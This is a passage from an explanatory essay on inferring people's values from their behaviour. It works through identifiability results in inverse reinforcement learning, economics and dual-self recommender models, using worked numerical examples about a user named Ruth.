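Choosing among compatible pairs requires a normative assumption, such as "people usually act in their own interest" or "what people do when tempted counts as a mistake". Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be.

In one of their examples, a person sees a manipulative advertisement and buys the product. The advertisement may have changed the person's values, making the purchase a sensible way to satisfy them. Or it may have left those values unchanged and made the person act against them. Both accounts predict the purchase. An advertiser who assumes that people always buy what they want will conclude that the person likes the product.

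Looking inside a person's head would provide more data, but we would still need assumptions to infer their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show which explanation is right, because one version would estimate her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if a variable labelled "probability of winning" does represent that probability. A brain has no labels, so a researcher would have to decide what its parts represent before inferring values from them.

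### Milder ambiguities

Some other ambiguities in reward inference do less harm. The shifts and rescalings of utility described in the last section leave a person's preferences unchanged. Amin and Singh (2016) call them "representational" in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Amin and Singh call an ambiguity "experimental" if the person has not yet faced a situation that would distinguish the possible rewards. If every clip Ruth sees is both short and funny, we cannot tell from her choices which quality she likes, but offering her a long funny clip would help. They prove that an experimenter who can design environments freely can remove all such ambiguity with only a small number of them.

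Their proof assumes that the person behaves optimally in every environment. Without that assumption, observing Ruth in new environments may not help, because a planner that ignores the reward function can reproduce her behaviour in each of them. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat the ambiguity between planner and reward as a third kind.

Whether an ambiguity matters also depends on how the reward function will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups together the reward functions that a given type of data cannot distinguish. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if every function in the group gives the same result.

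The last section described one such group, in which reward moves earlier or later along a path. Formally, a modeller can choose any function Φ that gives each situation a number, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where γ is the discount factor. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that even perfect behavioural data leave this function undetermined. That does no harm if the aim is only to find the best behaviour.

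Skalse and colleagues describe another ambiguity that is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose Ruth often presses a shuffle button that plays comedy or news with equal probability. If her presses fit a reward of 1 for each, they fit a reward of 4 for comedy and −2 for news equally well, because both average 1. If the developer then changes the button to play news nine times in ten, a press is still worth 1 under the equal rewards but −1.4 under the unequal ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on the outcomes of actions, such data may not constrain the learned reward at all wherever those outcomes have changed. A reward function that worked well in one version of an app may therefore be useless in the next.

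### The same problem in economics

Before machine learning researchers, economists studied a similar problem using dynamic discrete choice models, which infer what people want from a series of choices, such as decisions about education or retirement. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the standard version gives the same exponential choice probabilities as the Boltzmann rule. But economists attribute the randomness to influences that the person can see and the researcher cannot. On this view, each of the three times Ruth picked a lecture in her ten choices, it was the best option for her. Under the Boltzmann rule, at least some of her choices were mistakes. Since the formula and the data are the same, only a normative assumption separates the two readings.

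John Rust showed in 1994 that dynamic discrete choice models are not identifiable in general. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed what a researcher has to specify for exactly one set of utilities to fit the data: the discount factor, the distribution of the unseen influences, and the present and future value of one reference option. If the researcher makes different assumptions about these, a different set of utilities fits just as well.

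For example, suppose a lecture tonight brings Ruth a benefit of 4 tomorrow, a clip is worth 0, and her choices imply a total value of 1 for the lecture. If she ignores tomorrow, the lecture itself must be worth 1 to her, which means she enjoys it. If she gives tomorrow half the weight of today, the lecture itself is worth −1, and if she gives it 0.9 of the weight, −2.6. The weight can't be inferred from her choices, so neither can whether she enjoys lectures.

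Abbring (2020) notes that researchers usually choose a discount factor themselves. Some instead assume that some circumstance changes what a choice leads to but not how much the person enjoys it. Contrary to common intuition, this assumption doesn't generally narrow the discount factor to one value. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, show that a much-cited theorem about identifying hyperbolic discounting under this assumption has no implications for whether such models are identified, because its definition of "generically identified" includes models that are never identified. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) identifies the discount factor by adding assumptions about the shape of the payoffs.

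Putting off a task does not by itself show that a person is present-biased, meaning that they multiply the value of everything after today by some number below 1. In *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2019) consider a person who has to finish a task, such as paying a fine, before a deadline. A present-biased person may delay, but a person without the bias may also wait, hoping that tomorrow will be more convenient. Heidhues and Strack assume that the net benefit of doing the task varies randomly from day to day with a fixed distribution, and that an analyst knows the exact probability of the person finishing on each day.

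In their model, the probability that someone who has not yet finished a task will do so never falls as the deadline approaches. They prove that any such pattern fits any degree of present bias, including none, if the person is either fully aware or fully unaware of the bias and the analyst assumes a suitable distribution of benefits. In one example, two people have ten days to pay a parking fine before a $5 penalty. One has no present bias, and the other multiplies the value of all future costs and benefits by 0.7. With different distributions of costs, their probabilities of paying differ by less than 1 percent on every day.

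Standard statistical practice hides this problem. In another example, the person has no present bias, so the true present-bias parameter is 1. The analyst has unlimited data and knows the average and spread of the benefits, but has to guess the shape of their distribution. Several common shapes give estimates between 0.561 and 0.819, so an analyst using any of them would find a bias that doesn't exist. Some of these wrong shapes fit so well that an analyst with a realistic dataset would have no reason to suspect them. This also weakens the last section's nine-day task example. Hyperbolic discounting explains why Alice waited until the last day, but a series of inconvenient days might also explain it.

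Richer data can narrow down the present bias, as Heidhues and Strack show for an analyst who also knows how much the person would pay each day to keep the option of waiting. In their example, five days of such data give no useful estimate, while twenty give a precise one if the analyst also knows the person's long-run discount factor. *Temptation* (2024) compares decisions that people make on Monday about Wednesday with decisions they make on Wednesday itself. This identifies present bias on the assumption that Wednesday still feels like the future on Monday. Even then, the estimate shows only that people weigh things differently on the day, not that they are making a mistake.

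### Shared judgements and learned biases

An obvious reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that people infer one another's values all the time. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses it. Hardly anyone would conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people often do.

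Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in such cases. But their theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share normative assumptions that don't come from observation. An assistant can use the assumptions that nearly everyone shares to rule out absurd explanations, including the one where Ruth dislikes whatever she plans her day around. These assumptions are less useful for Ruth's evening clips, which some people would call a weakness and others a well-earned rest. The assistant most needs a normative assumption when people disagree like this.

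Shah and colleagues tested whether an algorithm can learn a person's biases if it starts with a few assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, so that many tasks together could be used to infer the planner. This is not enough, because a reversed planner paired with reversed rewards fits the behaviour equally well. They therefore also assumed either that the algorithm knows the true rewards in some tasks or that the person's planning is close to optimal.

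Their subjects were simulated agents moving around small grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned optimally. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting, and every type had a version that also acted with random noise. A neural network learned how the agents planned, and the algorithm used it to infer their rewards. Shah and colleagues then measured how much true reward an optimal plan based on the inferred rewards would earn:

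| Assumption | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent follows the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| The algorithm knows the rewards in some tasks | 89.5% |
| The learned planner starts near optimal and then adapts | 86.4% |
| The learned planner adapts without that start | 2.6% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming a fixed planner, but without the starting assumption that the agent was near-optimal, the method learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. Yet on new grids, this version correctly predicted 72 percent of an optimal agent's actions, compared with 64 percent for the version with the assumption. A developer who compared the two on predictions alone would have chosen the version that was worse at inferring values.

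These results came from simulations, and the neural network was itself a poor planner. For an optimal agent, replacing the network with an exact planning model raised the score from about 87 percent to 98 percent, so imprecise planning could cancel out the benefit of learning the biases. The assumptions may also fail where they matter most. Near-optimal planning is plausible for drivers choosing a route, but much less so for Ruth at ten in the evening. For route choice, Rawat and Rust cite a study that inferred preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

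A bias can even make inference easier if the modeller knows what it is. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole no matter which of the two prizes near it is larger, so their path doesn't show which prize they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, which reveals their preference.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) weakens the assumption of near-optimal behaviour in another way. It studies a person who chooses poorly at first but improves with practice, and proves that some methods can recover the person's preferences under certain conditions, while in other cases no guarantee is possible. The approach still requires the person to become good at getting what they want. If Ruth watches more clips every month, an observer who assumes that she is learning will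 conclude that she wanted clips all along.

### Acting under several explanations

An assistant may not need to know which explanation is correct. Partial identification uses the data and some credible assumptions to narrow the possibilities to a set, then looks for a decision that is acceptable across the whole set. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) takes this approach and questions whether simplicity is relevant to such decisions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies a similar idea to AI systems, examining which actions a system might still take when its past behaviour doesn't fully reveal how it models the world.

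Take the two explanations of Ruth's evenings from the start of this section. She gets a value of 1 from watching whichever option she values more and 0 from the other. The assistant can start a clip, start a lecture, or show both with autoplay off. Suppose for now that turning autoplay off removes the whole bias. Ruth then picks the option she values more 73 percent of the time, which gives an average regret of 0.27:

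| Action | Regret if she values clips more | Regret if she values lectures more | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a clip | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Start a lecture | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Show both, autoplay off | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Showing both options has the smallest worst-case regret, even if half of the bias remains. In that case, if Ruth values lectures more, she picks each option half the time, and the worst-case regret rises to 0.5. Showing both also helps distinguish the two explanations, which no amount of ordinary viewing could do. With the bias gone, Ruth should pick the clip 73 percent of the time under one explanation and 27 percent under the other, so her choices would start to show which is right within a few evenings.

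The worst-case rule does not account for how probable each explanation is. If the assistant had good reason to be 95 percent sure that Ruth values clips more, starting a clip would have an expected regret of 0.05, compared with 0.27 for showing both. But that confidence would have to come from a prior or another kind of evidence, because her ordinary viewing never changes the odds between the two explanations.

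The rule also depends on which explanations are in the set. Suppose the assistant adds one in which Ruth hates having to choose, so either video is worth 1 if it starts by itself and 0 if she has to pick it. The worst-case regret of showing both then rises to 1, and all three actions tie. If the set includes every possible reward function, the bound from Everitt and colleagues applies and no plan is safe. The assistant therefore still needs normative assumptions, but they only have to rule out enough explanations that one action is acceptable under all the rest.

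## Models with two hidden values: what a person picks and what they endorse

Dual-self models give every item two hidden values: how strongly it attracts a person at the moment of choosing, and how much it is worth to that person on reflection. Both values affect the person's choices, but the modeller makes the normative assumption that only the reflective one counts towards their welfare. Many of these models borrow the terms "system 1" for fast, impulsive decisions and "system 2" for slow, deliberate ones from psychology.

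Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, describes a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut has an impulsive value of 1 and a reflective value of −1. The smoothie has an impulsive value of 0 and a reflective value of 1. Resisting the donut takes effort, which subtracts ψ from the smoothie's reflective value for each unit of impulsive value given up. The smoothie's overall value is therefore 1 − ψ and the donut's is −1, so a dieter with ψ = 3 eats the donut.

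The same dieter may order the smoothie if the snack is for tomorrow, because delay reduces impulsive value more than reflective value. Suppose a one-day delay halves impulsive values and multiplies reflective values by 0.9. The smoothie's reflective advantage is then 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which exceeds the donut's impulsive advantage of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

This reversal helps to separate the two values. A choice for today depends only on the reflective advantage minus the cost of resisting, which is 2 − 3 = −1, and many other pairs of numbers have the same difference. A choice for tomorrow depends on a different combination of the same two numbers. A modeller who knows the two discount rates and can infer the strength of both preferences from choice frequencies can therefore work out both numbers. But choices alone generally don't reveal discount rates, as the last section explained.

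Peysakhovich shows that an algorithm that assumes a single rational planner can infer the wrong goals for such a person and recommend changes that leave them worse off. The two-value model defines "worse off" consistently, but Peysakhovich notes that it does so only "provided we assume system 2 utility is an individual's true utility".

Comparing choices from menus of different sizes can also separate the two values. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (Masatlioglu and Vu, 2025) models a person who, with probability α, picks the option they rank highest on reflection, and otherwise picks at random, with each option's chance proportional to its impulsive pull. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from menus of two and three options determine the reflective ranking, every option's pull and α.

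In one of their examples with four options, people choose one option 40 percent of the time in every pair and 31 percent of the time in every menu of three, less often than any rival in both cases. The model still identifies it as the best option. Its impulsive pull is only 0.1, compared with 0.3 for each of the others, but people also choose it whenever they reflect, which they do 20 percent of the time regardless of how many rivals there are. The model predicts that when all four options are available, people will choose it most often, 28 percent of the time compared with 24 percent for each of the others.

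This conclusion depends on the assumed formula, and Masatlioglu and Vu point out that the same formula describes someone who follows a recommended ranking with probability α. If the app labels a lecture "top pick" and Ruth follows the label one time in five, her choices will have the same pattern. The model would then identify the app's top pick as her best option.

### Why longer sessions can mean lower welfare

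Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. In their model, a person goes through a feed one item at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

| Symbol | Meaning in Ruth's case |
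|---|---|
| p | The chance that a clip hooks her, so that she watches the next one automatically |
| q | The chance, after each clip, that she still gets something out of watching |
| v̄ | The average reflective value of a clip while her interest lasts |
| W | What the same time would be worth to her elsewhere |

Ruth's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) clips on average, and each of them gives her a net benefit of v̄ − W. Once her interest has run out, further clips have no reflective value and each costs her W in lost time. But she can leave only after a clip that fails to hook her, so she watches another p/(1 − p) clips on average. Altogether:

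Welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that people foresee all this and stay away from a platform that would make their welfare negative. With v̄ = 1.5 and W = 1, different feeds would affect Ruth as follows:

| Feed | p | q | Clips per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 3.0 |
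| Hooks her half the time | 0.50 | 0.80 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Hooks her more often | 0.70 | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Hooks her more often still | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds lengthen Ruth's sessions from five clips to six, but one raises her welfare and the other lowers it. In the last three rows, the platform keeps making its feed more "moreish" (Kleinberg and colleagues' word for a high p), and Ruth's viewing rises steadily until she suddenly quits. Just before she quits, her viewing is at its highest and her welfare is zero.

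Recording the length of every session wouldn't let the platform tell p from q, because swapping them leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged. If q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, Ruth watches an average of five clips that she wants and one that she doesn't. If q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, she watches an average of two that she wants and four that she doesn't, so sessions still average six clips. In the second case, she would visit only if the clips were worth at least 3 each, but the platform doesn't observe their value.

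A moreish feed can benefit the person watching it. Suppose that the clips that hook Ruth are also better, so that v̄ = 1.5 + 0.8p, with q still at 0.8. Her welfare rises from 2.5 at p = 0 to 3.5 at p = 0.5, then starts to fall. Her viewing keeps growing until p is about 0.86. At that point, she watches eleven clips a session and gets no net benefit from them.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the most viewing is not the best one for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best one or hold interest for longer with less valuable items. A long series of instructional videos holds interest for longer in this way, without tempting anyone, if one short video would have been enough. They also prove that maximising viewing gives nearly the highest possible welfare if nothing in the feed is very moreish and all items have about the same value. It is hard to tell from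 viewing data whether a real feed meets these conditions, because p and v̄ are both hidden.

If Ruth rated each session afterwards, the platform could see whether she was happier with long sessions or short ones. In the model, once sessions pass a certain length, longer ones are better for her on average if q is greater than p, and worse if p is greater than q. Her ratings would therefore show which of the two numbers is p and which is q, provided that they measure reflective value.

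The platform could also suggest a break, which should make little difference to someone who is still interested but let someone who is only hooked leave. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this inference relies on the designer's understanding of what a break does, which cannot come from the data. Ruth might also leave because the break annoys her.

Some users try to show platforms the difference between what they pick and what they endorse. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user as having a reflective system that decides whether to open an item and an impulsive system that decides how long to stay. Suppose clips hold Ruth for ten minutes and lectures for five. A platform that maximises viewing time will prefer to show her lectures only if she opens fewer than half of the clips it offers. Refusing clips means giving up some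 enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so it is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that users who don't look that far ahead end up serving the platform's aim instead of their own. Giving users an optional signal that takes even a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to look.

### Inferring value from return visits

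Kleinberg and colleagues model what happens within a session, whereas Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use data on when people come back. They assume that a moreish session brings people back soon, but only a valuable one keeps bringing them back long afterwards.

They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which every event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use such processes for aftershocks. Ruth's rate of visits at any moment is a base rate μ plus a contribution from each past visit. A visit that took place s days ago contributes

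α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

The α₁ term represents the pull of moreish content, and the α₂ term represents the effect of valuable content. Each α is the average number of further visits that the session directly prompts through that effect, and each β is how fast the effect fades. Agarwal and colleagues assume that β₁ is larger than β₂, so the moreish effect fades faster. Both α's depend on what Ruth watched, so the model can estimate how moreish and how valuable different kinds of content are for her.

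They prove that the timing of visits determines both effects if several conditions hold:

- The two effects fade at different speeds.
- The platform already has an accurate description of every item.
- Ruth's sessions are varied enough to show how she responds to each feature in those descriptions.
- What she sees at a given time doesn't depend on when she visited before.
- There is at least one stretch of time during which the content on offer stays the same.

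Most recommenders violate the condition about earlier visits, because they update a person's feed after every session. If Ruth watches a cookery clip on Monday and therefore gets more of them on Tuesday, her visiting times influence the content whose effects the model is meant to estimate.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on data they generated from the model itself. The estimates of the two kinds of preference were very inaccurate when both effects faded at the same speed, and improved sharply as the difference between the speeds grew. That experiment used about a million visits by a single simulated user. At one visit an evening, Ruth would need about 2,800 years to make that many visits. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users, but this assumes that those users share hidden values.

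Even with unlimited data, the proof establishes only that one effect fades quickly and another fades slowly. Treating the slow one as value is a normative assumption. A nightly habit can last for years, and if its influence depended on what Ruth watched, the model would count that influence as value. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction. The model can also miss value, because Ruth may value a short course highly but have no reason to come back if it teaches her everything she wanted to know. Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that value and long-term retention are positively correlated, so return visits may still be a better guide to value than viewing time, at least on average.

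### Enrichment, temptation and the outside option

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, combine people's choices with their ratings. Each item has an enrichment value u and a temptation value v, which can differ from person to person. People choose the option with the highest choice score:

Choice score = λC × u + (1 − λC) × v

After consuming an item, they give it a rating that depends on a similar feedback score:

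Feedback score = λF × u + (1 − λF) × v

The choice weight λC and the feedback weight λF both lie between 0 and 1. Anwar and colleagues assume that λF is greater than λC for everyone, because rating something usually involves more thought than choosing it. They allow for temptation to affect ratings too, so Ruth may give a clip five stars partly because it was irresistible.

People can also reject everything the platform offers and take an outside option, such as sleeping or opening another app. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched after four months, and later watched it on a 15-hour flight. The film's enrichment value was presumably the same on the plane as at home, but there was little else to do on the plane.

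The best recommendation therefore depends on what a person would otherwise do. Suppose a lecture has an enrichment value of 0.9 but Ruth would accept it only 20 percent of the time, while a lively documentary has a value of 0.6 and she would accept it 70 percent of the time. If she would otherwise scroll through another app, with a value of 0.1, recommending the lecture gives an expected value of 0.26 and the documentary 0.45. If she would otherwise go to sleep, with a value of 0.8, the lecture gives 0.82 and the documentary 0.66, mostly because she is more likely to turn down the lecture and go to sleep.

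Anwar and colleagues prove that choosing the item with the highest expected enrichment in each round also maximises the total over many rounds. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which outside option is available at the time. In their model, showing more items can do harm, because one tempting clip next to a lecture may stop Ruth from picking the lecture.

The platform has to estimate u, v and both weights. Anwar and colleagues describe each person and each item with two short lists of numbers, one for enrichment and one for temptation. To get u or v, they multiply the matching numbers in the person's list and the item's list, then add the results. The first number in every person's list is 1, so the first number in an item's list represents the part of its appeal that everyone shares. The remaining numbers represent personal tastes, which average zero across users.

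The estimator uses a record of what the platform showed, what people chose and how they rated it. It searches for the values and weights that best reproduce the ratings while rarely giving a rejected option a higher choice score than the chosen one. The platform records when somebody took an outside option but not which one. Anwar and colleagues therefore assume that the choice scores of outside options are normally distributed and independent of their enrichment values. They suggest using short surveys to find the average enrichment of outside options.

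They tested the method on 1,000 simulated users, 250 items and 100 outside options. The most common feedback weight was about 0.75 and the most common choice weight about 0.25. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each recommender chose 15 items per round for another 50 rounds. The new method gave users more enrichment than recommending by enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks, even when it had to estimate all the values from the record. When the outside options were tempting and unenriching, the click-based recommender did better than the ratings-based one because it kept users away from those worse options.

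These simulated users followed the assumed formulas exactly, so the test shows that the method can work if the model is right. The test measured how much enrichment users received, which doesn't show how accurately the method estimated u, v and the weights.

Anwar and colleagues also ran a test on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens doesn't record which films people saw listed and which they picked, so the researchers simulated the clicks. They treated each of 25 sampled ratings per person as a choice and used a ratings-based recommender to reconstruct what the person might have been shown. They counted a rating for a film outside their sample as taking an outside option. They also set λF to 1 for everyone, reasoning that people visit MovieLens mainly to rate films and that temptation probably doesn't affect those ratings.

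The method then estimated temptation values and choice weights from this data, and Anwar and colleagues used the estimates as the true values in a new simulation. Their recommender again gave users the most enrichment. Only the ratings in this test came from real people. Anwar and colleagues assumed that ratings measure pure enrichment, and they did not ask the users whether the recommended films had enriched them.

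### Two settings that fit the same scores

Setting λF to 1 can change which item a person appears to endorse. Suppose a platform knows Ruth's exact scores for two items, which is more than ratings and clicks would normally reveal. Item A has a feedback score of 0.8 and a choice score of 0.9. Item B has a feedback score of 0.7 and a choice score of 0.2. With λC at 0.25, two different feedback weights give these hidden values:

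| Feedback weight | Enrichment of A | Temptation of A | Enrichment of B | Temptation of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λF = 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| λF = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Both rows reproduce all four scores exactly. For example, item B in the second row has a feedback score of 0.75 × 0.95 − 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.70 and a choice score of 0.25 × 0.95 − 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.20. But A is more enriching in the first row and B in the second, so which item a recommender should favour to serve Ruth's reflective values depends on a weight that these scores do not determine.

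The reason is that, for any allowed weights,

u = feedback score + k × (feedback score − choice score), where k = (1 − λF)/(λF − λC)

If temptation partly influences ratings, an item that scores higher in Ruth's ratings than in her choices must be even more enriching than its rating suggests. The size of the correction depends on k. Item B overtakes item A once k exceeds 1/6. If λC is 0.25, this happens when λF, Ruth's feedback weight, falls below about 0.89. Probably no one could tell by introspection whether that weight is 0.85 or 0.95.

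The assumption that λF is greater than λC rules out negative values of k. If Ruth gives one item a higher feedback score but a lower choice score than another, the first item is more enriching under every allowed pair of weights. The ambiguity arises for pairs like A and B, where the better-rated item is also the more tempting one.

The estimator has more information than two items provide, since it assumes that a few shared features explain everybody's values. This doesn't help for one user alone, because u and v can adjust to make any allowed weights fit that user's scores, however many items there are. Adding more users also doesn't help with the part of an item's appeal that is the same for everyone, because enrichment and temptation can be redefined as mixtures of each other, and adjusting all users' weights to match leaves every score unchanged.

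Differences in personal taste could in principle determine the weights, given enough users whose tastes and weights vary. If λF is 0.75 and λC is 0.25, a taste that affects enrichment shows up three times as strongly in a person's ratings as in their choices, while a taste that affects temptation shows up only a third as strongly. If λF were 1, tastes in temptation would not affect ratings at all. The assumption that λF is greater than λC would then be needed only to decide which of the two values to call enrichment.

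This solution needs the model's structure to be exactly right, including the number of features and the assumption that only enrichment and temptation affect choices and ratings. Some people may give documentaries high ratings because they want to seem cultivated. This wish would affect their ratings more than their choices, which is the same pattern that is used to identify enrichment in the model. Anwar and colleagues say that their framework identifies enrichment and temptation, but their only theorem is about the best recommendation once those values are known.

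### Which self counts

Even if a platform could accurately estimate both of Ruth's values for every clip, it would still need a reason to act on the reflective one. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly choose to treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences. Their formula therefore gives a clip no value once Ruth's reflective interest has run out, however much she enjoys it.

In the earlier example where the feed hooked her half the time, she watched one extra clip per session and her welfare fell from 2.5 to 1.5. If her enjoyment of that clip counted for 1.2, she would behave the same way but her welfare would rise to 2.7, because the clip would be worth slightly more than the time it took.

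Impulsive enjoyment may deserve some weight, because reflection can be mistaken, as when Ruth's snobbish friend leads her to look down on clips. Quick judgements can also be good. Masatlioglu and Vu allow for people whose impulsive and reflective systems rank every option in the same order, and cite Daniel Kahneman's view that intuition can be accurate.

Defenders of dual-self models can reply that the reflective self need not be hostile to pleasure. Kleinberg and colleagues' sensible host doesn't ban potato chips, and in their model a somewhat moreish feed can be the best one. If Ruth thinks it over and decides an hour of clips is a good way to end a hard day, the clips have a high reflective value. This is a good reply, but it makes the models depend heavily on measuring what Ruth would endorse after careful thought, and a star rating or a return visit may measure that poorly.

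People's attempts to restrict their own future choices, like the screen-time limits in the first section, provide some evidence of what their reflective side values. Peysakhovich gives the example of someone who pays a personal trainer to force them out of bed for a six o'clock workout. The payment shows that the person endorsed the plan when they paid, though they may feel differently at six in the morning.

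A person may also have more than one reflective view of an item. Shirali describes someone who wants calm music while working and finds a favourite singer too distracting, but who may later want to relax by listening to that singer for hours. Both wishes are reflective, so a model that gave each song a single reflective value would be wrong on one of the two occasions. Shirali avoids this by letting a person's values differ between sessions.

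Anwar and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that a recommender has to serve one self or the other. A recommender that maximises clicks is not neutral, because it acts on whatever drives people's choices in the moment. Their argument is right, but it doesn't show which self the recommender should serve. They also suggest letting users choose between the two kinds of recommender at the start, and predict that users would always choose the one that promotes enrichment, because it serves the self making the choice.

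That prediction depends on when the platform asks. Ruth might choose the enriching recommender at breakfast and switch to the other one at ten in the evening. Her evening choice applies every night if the switch takes effect immediately, but her breakfast choice does if the switch is delayed until the next morning. The designer sets that delay, and so determines which of her two choices applies at night.

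## Ratings, surveys and direct questions as reference points

Anwar and colleagues used MovieLens ratings as an anchor by assuming that temptation never affects them. An anchor is a signal whose relation to the hidden value is assumed to be known, and the modeller uses it to interpret all the other signals. If Ruth's ratings measure what she values on reflection, then choice bias must explain why she keeps choosing a clip that she rates low. But if her ratings partly measure how cultivated she wants to seem, she may have rated the clip low for that reason.

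### An anchor on Twitter

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) applies this idea to notifications about tweets, using three days of data from Twitter (now X). Its hidden variable V is 1 if a user values a notification and 0 otherwise. The observed signals include opening the notification, liking the tweet, replying and lingering on it. Its goal is to estimate the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did, rather than give these signals fixed weights as platforms usually do.

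"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" uses Twitter's "See less often" button as its anchor, assuming that users never value a notification they mark this way. The paper argues that the like button would be a worse anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

A simplified case with invented numbers shows how the anchor works. Suppose users like 4 percent of the posts they mark "see less often" and 10 percent of all posts. If they like other unvalued posts at the same rate as the marked ones, that rate is also 4 percent. Let v be the share of posts that users value, and x the share of those valued posts that they like:

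0.10 = v·x + (1 − v)·0.04

This equation has two unknowns, v (the share of posts that users value) and the share of those posts that they like. Users could value 70 percent of posts and like 12.6 percent of those, or value 50 percent and like 16 percent of those. The data rule out only a v below 6.25 percent, because users would then have to like more than 100 percent of the posts they value.

Milli and colleagues set the missing share, P(V = 1), to 0.5 as a prior. They say the choice matters little because it only rescales the results. That is true for ranking in the simplified case. The probability that a user values a post they liked is 88 percent if v is 0.7 and 80 percent if v is 0.5. If users also reply to 1.5 percent of marked posts and 2 percent of all posts, the corresponding probabilities for a reply are 77.5 and 62.5 percent, so a like is stronger evidence than a reply under either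 prior. But a platform that sends notifications only for posts with at least a 70 percent chance of being valued would include the replied-to posts if v is 0.7 and exclude them if v is 0.5. The prior would also affect the ranking if users valued, say, most posts from friends but few about news.

### The independence assumptions

The 4 percent figure applies to all unvalued posts only if marking and liking are independent among those posts. Milli and colleagues first tried a model in which all behaviours are independent once value is known, but it gave an impossible probability of −1.19 that a user valued a notification they had clicked. By the arithmetic above, users had clicked on marked notifications about 4.4 times as often as on notifications in general. People often look at something before rejecting it, so the notifications they mark are not typical of the ones they don't value.

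Milli and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. In their network, value affects every behaviour except whether the user happens to look at the notifications tab. Their proof that the anchor identifies the rest, given the prior and a few other quantities, needs three assumptions:

- Whatever else the user has done, valuing a notification changes the chance that they mark it.
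- Marking a notification doesn't affect any other behaviour in the network.
- Once a user has marked a notification, whether they opened it first makes no difference to the probability that they value it.

The estimates depended heavily on which links the network contained:

| Behaviour | All behaviours independent given value | Only required steps linked | Opening also linked to marking |
|---|---|---|---|
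| Clicking on the notification | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watching a video | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replying | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Liking | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Lingering for over 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The middle model includes links for required steps, such as opening a tweet before replying to it. Most behaviours still appeared to lower the probability of value below the prior of 0.5. The final model adds the link from opening a notification to marking it.

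The method also requires an estimate of how often users open notifications that they value. Milli and colleagues estimated this by comparing notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. For example, if users opened 5 percent of the random notifications and 15 percent of the chosen ones, the estimate would be that they opened 25 percent of those they valued. If the algorithm had learned to choose notifications that tempt people to click, this step would count temptation as value. Milli and colleagues give a similar warning and call the step a heuristic.

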